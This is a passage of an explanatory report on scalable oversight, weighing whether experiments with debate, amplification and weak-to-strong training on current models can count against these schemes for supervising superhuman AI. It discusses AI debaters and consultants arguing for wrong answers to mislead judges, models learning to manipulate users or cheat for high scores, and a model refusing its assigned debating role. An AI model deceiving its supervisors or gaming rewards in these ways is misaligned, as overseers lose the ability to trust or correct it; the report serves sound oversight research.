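# Whether experiments on current AI models can refute schemes for supervising superhuman AI

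## Three schemes for supervising superhuman AI and how they are tested now

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to keep human supervision accurate when an AI system is more capable than its supervisors. Its best-known proposals are debate, amplification and weak-to-strong training. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides who is right. In amplification, a supervisor answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants, then trains a model on the result. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker one. All three are meant for systems that outperform people broadly. Researchers test them on current models, using some substitute for the missing superhuman ability.

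Developers need ways to supervise superhuman AI because the standard training technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on human judgement. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this very effective when the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. But if a superhuman assistant wrote a million lines of extremely complicated code, no human reviewer could reliably judge whether the code followed the user's intentions or was safe to run. OpenAI's leading alignment researchers concluded in 2023 that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" (quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*).

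Some tasks already have this problem. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls them "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. One could judge an economic policy by waiting several years to see how the economy grew, but a model would learn very slowly from such feedback. Developers instead use a short-term proxy, and a model that optimises hard for a proxy can learn the wrong thing. If the proxy is user-reported satisfaction, for example, the model may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Feedback from a supervisor who cannot tell good work from bad is therefore worse than noisy, because it starts to reward work that only looks good.

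### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves (self-play), as Go programs do. After training, developers can skip the debate and take the agent's answer.

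Suppose two agents debate where the judge should go on vacation. One says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is a large tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it. The agents choose that path as each looks for the weakest spot in the other's case.

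The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, each agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. They hypothesize that optimal play by superhuman systems would then produce "honest, aligned information far beyond the capabilities of the human judge".

Irving and colleagues support the hypothesis with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. They replace the human with a judge that can only run fast (polynomial-time) computations. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent gives it a proposed solution to check, it can solve those in NP. If it watches two perfect debaters, it can solve those in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there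 are below a very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. The judge does only some addition and one test, whereas the best known direct method takes exponentially long. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy. The theorem assumes optimal play and a judge that makes no mistakes, and experiments must determine whether trained models and human judges come close enough to meeting these assumptions.

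The same 2018 paper reported the first experiment. Language models of the time could not sustain an argument, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. When those were random pixels from the digit, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate version, two agents saw the whole image and each committed to a digit, one honestly and the other falsely. They then took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge, who picked whichever of the two digits fitted better. Neither agent could misreport a pixel. The liar could try all nine wrong digits, and the honest agent lost the image if any of them worked. Even so, judge accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar could change its digit during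 the game, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the early debate experiments promising but said more research was needed to determine whether the approach scales. The agents were a search procedure with direct access to the judge, and they could not forge evidence. The experiments therefore support the idea that honesty has an advantage when every disagreement can be settled by a verifiable fact. They provide little evidence about whether it has the same advantage when a human judge listens to a persuasive speaker.

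### Amplification

In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a person H trains an AI agent X and can get help from several copies of X. The person breaks a question into subquestions, passes each to a copy of X and combines the answers. The combined system of person and copies is written $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. X then learns to predict this system's answers directly, without splitting the question. At first X answers at random, so the combined system is no better than the person alone, and X learns the simple answers. The person can then combine simple answers from X into slightly harder ones, X learns those, and the cycle repeats.

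To choose between two designs for a public transit system, for example, the person might ask copies of X to compare how useful the designs are, what each costs in total and what could go wrong. The question of usefulness splits further into which routes or groups of riders each design serves badly and how much traffic to expect. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as what risks to accept, and ideally X learns these along with the skill. If all goes well, the final agent approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person, working on tasks that no member could judge alone.

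The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy. The collaboration can be inefficient, since X can still learn from ten copies that together perform 10% better than one.

Christiano and colleagues tried the training loop on five toy problems. In one of them, the agent had to say where an element ends up after a shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. This problem is easy to decompose, because repeating the shuffle $2k$ times is the same as repeating it $k$ times and then $k$ times again. The agent learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 example decompositions per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. However, a hand-written program did the decomposing in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments shed no light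 on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, which is the scheme's key assumption.

### Weak-to-strong training

Debate and amplification aim to improve the supervisor's verdicts. Weak-to-strong training accepts that the verdicts contain errors and relies on the strong model to generalise past them. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, set it up in three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers for some task, and let it label new examples. Its labels contain mistakes.
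2. Train a large model on those flawed labels.
3. Train the same large model on correct answers instead, to find the best performance it can reach.

The first step gives the weak performance, the second the weak-to-strong performance and the third the strong ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

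$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers scores 90%. The PGR is then 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

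Burns and colleagues argue that a strong model can outperform the weaker model that supervises it because the weak labels only have to elicit knowledge the strong model already has. For example, a model able to write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. The risk is that the strong model instead learns to predict its supervisor's labels, mistakes included. In their first experiments, the students almost always outperformed their teachers, though by margins that varied widely between tasks. They suggest that, with "much more progress", weak supervisors might reliably elicit knowledge from much stronger models on some key tasks, enough to build a superhuman safety classifier and use it in aligning other models.

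The strong ceiling in the formula requires correct answers, which nobody has for a task that humans cannot evaluate. Researchers can therefore report PGR only for tasks that someone could already grade.

### Imitating a superhuman system

Tests of all these schemes share a limitation. The experimenter has to create a capability gap (a difference in ability between the supervised system and its supervisor, by some stated measure) on questions whose answers the experimenter knows but hides from the supervisor.

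One design, called sandwiching, puts a person in the weak role. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) from a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result only at the end. For instance, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on large amounts of both valid and debunked medical research. In a current version, described in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert directs a coding model in plain language, and an expert who takes no part in the work evaluates the result.

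Julian Michael explains the further step needed to draw conclusions about superhuman systems in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If a scheme lifts non-experts to expert level, that is evidence that the same scheme would let experts get reliable superhuman performance. This assumes that whatever helped a layperson supervise a mediocre model will also help an expert supervise a far better one.

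Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in their own experiment by leaving out the experts and using multiple-choice questions with a known answer key, which the participants never saw. Most later studies do the same.

In a second design, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a science-fiction story in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and asked the judge a comprehension question about it. The two AI debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked each quote as verified if it appeared there. The idea goes back to the pixel game, where Irving and colleagues explained that they were replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" because they had no system that thought better than people. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that access to information is only one way a future model may be stronger than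 its supervisor. Sam Bowman also points out a practical limit in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. In a long enough debate, the debaters end up quoting the whole story, so the judge can read it and ignore the argument.

The third design uses a smaller model in place of the human. Burns and colleagues did this for weak-to-strong training, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did it for debate, with judges that were mostly weaker models than the debaters. The debate study included tasks in mathematics, logic and science where nothing was hidden from the judge, so the judge was at a disadvantage only in skill. Because model judges are cheap, the study could cover nine tasks with about five million model calls. But a small model may fail in different ways from a person.

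"Capability gap" therefore means different things in different studies. Burns and colleagues measure it as a difference in training compute, across seven orders of magnitude. For Khan and colleagues, the gap is mainly that the overseer has not read a story that the AI has read. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players, to score overseers and the systems they oversee by who wins. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a given game wins about one time in eleven.

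A judge's accuracy under a scheme has to be compared with a baseline. The direct-answer baseline is the judge's accuracy when answering the question alone, with no AI help. If a scheme cannot beat this, the judge gains nothing from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced a second baseline, consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer with no opponent and the judge questions it. The experimenters make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, and according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), it has the same structure as the ordinary case where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

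In the hidden-story experiment of Khan and colleagues, AI judges scored 48% on the direct-answer baseline, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. A judge who could read the story scored 92.5%. Debate beat consultancy by 22 points, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant often argues for a wrong answer. They would count a clear win over the direct-answer baseline as strong evidence.

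### The question these tests leave open

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier results on debate as gains in some settings and no effect in others, especially where nothing is hidden from the judge. Proponents often answer that the tests used weak debaters, models that were not trying to deceive anyone, and small capability gaps, and so did not reproduce the conditions the schemes are designed for, in which the supervised system is superhuman, strongly optimised and possibly deceptive. Experimenters accept part of this objection. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge and the model it supervised had similar architectures and training data, and the paper cautions that a gap between humans and superhuman AI may bring qualitatively different failures.

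The reply that the test conditions were wrong may well be correct, but a scheme's defenders can give it after any bad result, and it applies equally to the successes.

Models already outperform people in some fields. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) describe mathematics as already automated. They also report Christiano's view that current training produces models that increasingly cheat to get high scores, and that no one yet has a reliable remedy. Developers may therefore have to decide whether to rely on debate, amplification or weak-to-strong training before anyone can test these schemes under the conditions they are meant for. What result on current models, if any, should count against these schemes, and would their proponents agree to it before seeing the data?

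## The case that the mixed results already count against the schemes

If debate works as its proponents hope, judges who read both sides of an argument should do better than judges who read neither. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at New York University and Google DeepMind tested versions of this prediction, and in several reasonably fair tests the judges gained little or nothing. The two main tests of amplification on realistic material also gave disappointing results. The sceptical case rests on these findings, and it is weaker against weak-to-strong training, because in the first experiments on that method the students almost always outperformed their teachers.

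### People judging written debates, 2022

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a single round of argument with people as both debaters and judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. (Khan and colleagues later used the same dataset with AI debaters.) Each question had one correct option and one tempting wrong option. Fourteen experienced freelance writers read the stories. For each question, a writer argued for one option in at most 500 characters and picked up to three supporting quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their option, and the bonus was five times larger if the option was wrong, so they had a strong reason to argue well for wrong answers.

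The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with each story, far too little time to read it. Some saw only the story, some also saw both writers' quotations, and some saw the story, quotations and arguments. On the roughly half of questions with the most carefully chosen wrong option, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments added. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

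The quotations helped the judges, much as the pixels did in the 2018 digit game. The persuasive arguments, which that game had left out, did not help. Judges also favored longer arguments. Every ten extra words made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose that option, although arguments for correct options were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

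Parrish and colleagues described the experiment as limited in scope and "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. Their explanation for the result was that each writer had argued without seeing the other side's argument, so nobody could point out its flaws, and perhaps debate needs more than one turn.

Six months later the group tested that explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hiring writers to rebut the existing arguments. They recruited 32 judges, kept the best 16 and gave them up to five minutes per judgement, with the option to abstain. Without any arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%. They were right 72.8% of the time with the opening arguments and 72.2% with the rebuttals as well, and their rate of wrong answers rose to about 20%.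 None of these differences was statistically significant. When the group changed the payments so that judges gained more by abstaining when unsure, both groups of judges gave wrong answers about 13% of the time.

Poorly written arguments do not explain the result well. Two people rated a sample of the arguments on a ten-point scale, and the average was above 7. They rated arguments for correct answers higher than those for wrong ones, so the honest side had the better case, yet the judges did not benefit. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points in accuracy, but a large gain would probably have shown. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate "is not a helpful format" for reading comprehension and may even harm accuracy when judges have little reason to abstain. They thought it might still help on other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

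### Non-programmers judging debates about code, 2024

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots from 2024 in which AI debaters argued over questions about computer code before judges who could not program. Earlier debate experiments had mostly given the judge less to read than the debaters. The NYU researchers wanted a judge with no relevant expertise, which is closer to the position of a human expert facing a superhuman system.

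Each judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, one of them correct. The models argued for both outputs in debates and for only one in consultancies, and the judge could question them and search the web. In each pilot, five judges each took part in two debates and two consultancies, for a total of ten of each.

The first pilot used easy programming problems, with GPT-4 Turbo as the arguing model. Judges were right in eight of ten debates and all ten consultancies. The second used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, and judges were right in eight of ten debates and nine of ten consultancies. In both pilots, judges were also less confident in the correct answer after a debate than after a consultancy (75.5% versus 82% in the first, 65.5% versus 70% in the second).

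Over both pilots, the judges made four mistakes in 20 debates and one in 20 consultancies, so they did slightly worse with an opponent present. But the samples are so small that, if the two formats were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that unfavourable to debate about one time in six. The pilots also had no direct-answer baseline, so they cannot show whether either format helped.

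The transcripts are a further reason for caution, because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. One program counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the text "Hello world", so the correct answer was zero. A consultant assigned to argue that the answer was one claimed that the program followed an abstract, metaphorical logic, and the judge took its evasiveness as a sign that it was wrong. In another case, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when the prompt hinted at misleading someone, and sometimes it switched sides and argued for the correct answer. On the harder problems, the honest debaters also made many mistakes.

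The postmortem did not treat this as a negative result for debate. The experiment was meant to reproduce a situation in which an AI can exploit a person's ignorance, and judges' 90 to 100% accuracy in consultancy showed that these models could not. The team dropped the project in that form. This reason for discounting the result is better than it may look to a sceptic, because it depends on judges' accuracy in consultancy, not in debate. A perfect debate score alongside a perfect consultancy score would have been uninformative for the same reason. The pilots therefore add very little to the case against debate, but they do show how hard it was in 2024 to build the test that Parrish and colleagues had suggested.

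### Nine tasks and four AI judges, 2024

Kenton and colleagues ran the largest test of debate from this period. They took 128 questions from each of their nine datasets and cut every question down to two options, the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. The tasks fell into three groups:

- In three hidden-text tasks, the debaters could read an article and the judge could not.
- Five closed tasks hid nothing from the judge. They covered school mathematics (with short programs as the answers), formal logic, graduate-level science, general knowledge and common misconceptions.
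- One multimodal task combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. In each of three rounds it wrote four drafts and submitted the one it rated most persuasive. Four models of different strength then judged the debates.

Debate beat consultancy in all three groups of tasks. The comparison with the direct-answer baseline was much less favourable.

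| Judge | Hidden-text tasks: debate against answering alone | Closed tasks: debate against answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, and on the multimodal task its accuracy with debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy alone (p = 0.11). If debate had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 11% of the time.

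Kenton and colleagues argue that little can be learned about scalable oversight from two of the judges on the closed tasks, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. For the other two, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, they report "either small or no benefit". Only the GPT-3.5 result was significant, and it would not be if the usual threshold were lowered from 0.05 to 0.025 to correct for testing two judges.

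The closed tasks matter more than the hidden-text tasks for the sceptical case. When the judge has not read the article, almost any honest quotation from it will help, so a gain from debate is unsurprising. Even then, judges of every strength did best when they read the article themselves. On the closed tasks the judge lacks only skill, which is the gap a superhuman system would create. In their earlier study, Khan and colleagues also included some questions with nothing hidden, and there too debate did no better than answering directly, though they tested only judges that were the same model as the debaters.

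Other findings in the study also weaken the case for debate. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, which fits the null result Parrish and colleagues got when they added a second turn. Letting the debaters submit a single draft instead of the most persuasive of four made no substantial difference either. Kenton and colleagues call this second finding a "mildly negative sign", because picking the most persuasive draft is a simple stand-in for training a debater to win, and they regard the finding about rounds the same way.

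Debate's advantage over consultancy also shrinks in a more realistic comparison. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at the cases in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argued for the answer that the model itself would have given. On the hidden-text tasks, judges in these cases were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and weaker judges did better with a consultant. The main reason is that the model's own answer was usually right (84% of the time on the closed tasks), and an opponent gives the judge a reason to doubt it.

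This gives the sceptic only limited support, because the opposing debater is there to help when the model is wrong. In those cases judges were much more accurate with a debate than with a consultant, who persuaded them about as often when wrong as when right. A developer who trains on the judge's verdicts may well accept some lost accuracy in order to reward convincing errors less often.

Kenton and colleagues read their results overall as "weakly promising". They acknowledge that debate did not clearly beat direct answering, but remain optimistic for two reasons. The models had only been prompted to debate, whereas the scheme calls for training them on the judge's verdicts. The judges had also been fine-tuned mostly on answering questions directly, so they may have lacked practice at judging debates.

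Both reasons are testable, and later experiments have taken up the first. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* report better results. This report returns to both papers below when it discusses debater strength. The results from 2022 to 2024 are therefore early evidence on debate.

### Amplification's thin record

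Amplification has had far fewer tests. In the toy problems of Christiano and colleagues, a hand-written program split up the questions, which left open whether people can split up real ones. Ought, a research organisation, set out to study this with human participants and no machine learning, in a project it called factored cognition (Ought 2018). The project asked whether people could answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces, each handled by people who "don't know the big picture". This restriction matters because in amplification each copy of the model sees only its own subquestion.

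Ought first had people break down whole tasks and in 2019 moved to a narrower problem, breaking down the evaluation of an expert's work. Ought (2020) reported an experiment on film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert, which went as follows:

1. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations."
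2. The expert built a case for the claim out of supporting subclaims, each backed by quotations from the review. The expert did this for false claims too.
3. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step.
5. Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed, so one weak step was enough to reject it.

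The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 individual judgements. Ought compared judges who saw only the claim with judges who saw one layer of quotations and with judges who saw subclaims and quotations in two layers. The table gives the results at the most favourable settings. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

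| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 1.00 | 0.08 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 | 69% |

Accuracy rises with depth, as amplification requires. However, Ought chose the settings for each row after seeing the data, and the results depend heavily on them. The settings determined how to combine several people's estimates and how high the combined estimate had to be for a step to pass. Under three other settings, accuracy for the deepest version ranged from 55% to 67%. Under one plausible setting, nine false claims passed and 12 of the 24 true claims failed. Ought called the method "brittle" because different people gave widely different estimates for the same step, and said the data did not show whether two layers were better than one.

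Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The reviewer had called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The evidence that they were older was scattered through a review of about 5,000 characters, and the second expert could rebut the claim only with short quotations. Someone who read the whole review would easily have seen the mistake, but no single passage was enough to reveal it.

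Ought suggested remedies, including rebuttals in the expert's own words, simpler steps and deeper trees, and expected that a tree five layers deep would reliably judge a wider range of claims. It had tried none of these remedies when it published, and does not appear to have reported a test at that depth since. One reader, commenting on Owain Evans's announcement of the experiments on the forum LessWrong, asked what had happened and what it implied about "the viability of factored-cognition style alignment schemes".

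In the other substantial test, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI to summarise whole novels, as reported in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A fixed procedure cut each book into chunks. The model summarised the chunks, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries at each level, and they needed to read only the short text in front of them. The team estimated that collecting the same kind of data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Wu and colleagues, who included Christiano, describe the method as an instance of amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task.

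Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a seven-point scale. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

Two findings bear directly on amplification. Whole-book summaries scored well below the summaries at any single level because errors from lower levels accumulated on the way up. Training on the upper levels also brought no improvement. A model trained on just the first section of the tree did about as well as one trained on all of it, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Amplification needs each round of combined answers to teach the model something the previous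 round could not. The same comparison also offers some favourable evidence, since what the model learned on short passages carried over to whole books.

Wu and colleagues state that splitting up the task "could be fundamentally limiting". Their model saw only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. Better splitting might prevent this error, but they doubt it would solve every case. For example, growing resentment between two characters may show only in small details spread over many chapters, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. Ought's judges had much the same difficulty with the film reviews.

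Neither project tested the complete scheme. Ought had people check arguments that experts had already built, so nobody had to find the right subquestions, and no model learned from the results. Wu and colleagues split books by a fixed rule and did not train one model to summarise a whole book in one step. In amplification, that training is supposed to turn a slow team into a fast system. People can also already summarise a novel and check the summary, given enough time. The two projects are weak evidence against amplification, but no stronger experiment supports it.

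No one appears to have tested amplification directly since 2024. Recent papers cite it as a proposal but study other methods. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists five experimental papers on debate and mentions amplification only among the proposed methods. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) comes closest, but it has critics examine earlier critiques, which it describes as closer to debate than to splitting up a task. It cites the 2018 and 2021 papers as the earlier work on decomposition. A possible reason for the lack of tests is that human decomposition "is hard to scale to complex tasks", as *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) puts it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a method for tasks that do not split easily.

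Some sceptics rely more on ordinary working life than on these experiments. They point out that companies often divide problems badly, and argue that amplification can help align AI only if nearly every part of the alignment problem is divisible, since one indivisible part could spoil the whole. Others reply that groups achieve things no individual can, often by dividing the work. Both observations are true, but they don't settle whether the hard parts of supervising a superhuman system can be split.

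### From small gains to lower odds

The sceptic can argue from several inconclusive experiments, as long as a null result is somewhat more likely if a scheme does not work than if it does. Suppose someone initially thinks debate has a 50% chance of working. Because early tests are crude, they expect a test to show no gain 60% of the time even if debate works, and 80% of the time if it does not. Each independent null result then multiplies the odds in favour of debate by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. After three null results, the odds have fallen from 1 to about 0.42, a probability of about 30%.

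The figures are invented, but they show what the inference depends on. The results have to be independent, and the two studies by Parrish and colleagues share their stories and opening arguments, so together they count for less than two independent results. The same person also has to raise the odds after a success, such as the gains on hidden-text tasks. Most of all, the inference depends on the difference between 80% and 60%. A defender who says that a test used the wrong conditions is claiming that the two numbers are equal, in which case a null result should change nobody's mind.

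One such claim may be right, but the sceptic objects to the way they have followed one another. When one round of argument failed to help, the next suggestion was a second round, which also failed. Then came technical subjects, but on code the models could not argue well enough to test the idea, and on mathematics and logic the judges gained little or nothing. The next explanation was that neither debaters nor judges had received the right training. Ought proposed deeper trees, and Wu and colleagues hoped for better training schedules. Each suggestion is sensible, but if a new explanation is always available after a disappointing result, the explanations start to look like ways of protecting the scheme.

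Nobody appears to have published the charge that debate or amplification is unfalsifiable, so it still needs to be tested. The conduct of the researchers who ran these experiments does not fit it especially well. Parrish and colleagues tested their own explanation within six months and reported plainly that it had failed. Kenton and colleagues said what result would have been strong evidence for debate, acknowledged that they had not found it, and described two of their findings as mildly negative. However, neither they nor the NYU team said what result would persuade them to give debate up.

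## The reply that the experiments test the wrong conditions

Proponents who discount the disappointing results usually say that the experiments did not test the superhuman, strongly optimised and possibly deceptive systems that the schemes are meant for. In effect, they blame an auxiliary assumption, a claim separate from the scheme that is needed to derive a prediction from it. For example, the claim that debate works implies that 16 judges will answer more questions correctly after reading two arguments only if the debaters argue well and know more than the judges. If the prediction fails, either the scheme or one of these assumptions may be wrong.

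It can be fair to blame a bad result on the assumptions connecting the experiment to the scheme, rather than on the scheme itself. This reply is more convincing if the proponent doubted those assumptions before seeing the result and would discount good results for the same reason.

### When proponents gave the reply

The oldest form of the reply is that real debaters fall short of the perfect play the theory assumes. It predates every test of debate with language models, so nobody invented it to explain away a failure. In May 2018, Irving and colleagues proved their theorem for perfect play and acknowledged that no practical system would achieve it. They hoped that agents close to perfect play would sometimes miss an argument but never intentionally mislead the judge, and they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

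Irving and colleagues were optimistic, however, about learning a great deal from early experiments in which people debated each other, in areas where the debaters had much more time, information or expertise than the judge. The 2022 reading experiments fit that description.

Other explanations came after the results they explain. Parrish and colleagues suggested more rounds after their first null result and technical subjects after their second. In November 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* explained both null results by three differences from its own experiment, which used skilled human debaters and found that debate beat consultancy:

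- The new debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked another round of criticism.
- Judges could question the debaters.
- Judges saw only the passages that debaters quoted, whereas the 2022 judges could skim the story and perhaps learned more from that than from the arguments.

The team changed all three things at once, so its success does not establish which one mattered. Later tests with AI debaters gave little support to two of them. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were exactly as accurate when they could question the debaters as when they only read a transcript, and Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds did not help judges. The remaining explanation is a version of the reply about small capability gaps.

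Many statements of the reply come from researchers' lists of the limitations of their own results. Burns and colleagues published theirs in December 2023 with largely encouraging results. In February 2024, Khan and colleagues attached three warnings to a positive result. Their debaters' only advantage over the judges was having read the story, their models leaned towards honesty, and the judges had a tool that verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues, reporting mixed results in July 2024, noted that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training on the judge's verdicts has converged, and that they had done no such training.

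Julian Michael, who worked on the 2023 experiment, gave the clearest defence after the fact. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from late 2024, he called the DeepMind results "a little bit disappointing". He explained that current models are not very good at debating or judging, and said that debate probably needs the kind of investment that companies already make in RLHF. That may be true, but it puts a proper test beyond the means of most researchers. Michael acknowledged that the work might suit well-resourced organisations best.

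### Why the theory supports the reply

Suppose that on some question an honest debater uses strategy $h$ and a liar uses strategy $l$, and let $V(h,l)$ be the probability that the judge sides with the honest debater. The theory of debate concerns the best honest strategy when it faces the liar that is most dangerous to it:

$$v^* = \max_h \min_l V(h,l).$$

If $v^*$ is high, honesty wins under best play. An experiment with one honest debater $h_0$ and one liar $l_0$ measures only $V(h_0,l_0)$, which can be higher or lower than $v^*$. A weak honest debater pulls the measured value down and a weak liar pushes it up. What an experimenter can establish is a pair of bounds:

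$$\min_l V(h_0,l) \;\le\; v^* \;\le\; \max_h V(h,l_0).$$

To show that honesty wins, an experimenter has to fix one honest debater and let the liar try any strategy. Showing that honesty loses requires fixing one liar and finding that no honest debater can beat it. Irving and colleagues stated the first condition in 2018, writing that an honest agent that "wins against any liar" would show honesty to be the optimal strategy.

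Their digit game came close to meeting it, because both players chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations and scoring them with the actual judge. Nobody can search English arguments this way. Most experiments with language models have instead prompted one model to argue each side, so they test a single pair of strategies, both of which may be far from the best.

Someone who says that a test's null result is no evidence about whether debate works has to say the same of its successes, as the odds calculation used for the sceptic's case shows. If a null result is equally likely whether or not debate works, then so is a success, because the probabilities of the two results add up to one.

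When a test is biased, the weight of a null result depends on the direction of the bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harsh test shows no gain 80% of the time if debate works and 95% of the time if it does not. A null result then lowers the odds that debate works only slightly, multiplying them by 0.84 (0.8/0.95), while a success multiplies them by 4 (0.2/0.05). Now suppose an easy test shows no gain 10% of the time if debate works and 50% of the time if it does not. A null result then multiplies the odds by 0.2, and a success by only 1.8. A proponent can therefore play down a null result by showing that the test was too harsh, but not by showing that it was too easy.

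### Weak debaters

Better debaters would help the judge if the honest side improved more than the dishonest side, and hurt if the reverse happened. The researchers' own error analyses seem to favour the proponents. When Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer, the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually a poor choice of quotations. They concluded that their AI debaters were "far from optimal". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports the same for skilled people, who failed to present important evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. (Judges were at fault too. In 38% of these debates they missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% they stopped after one round.)

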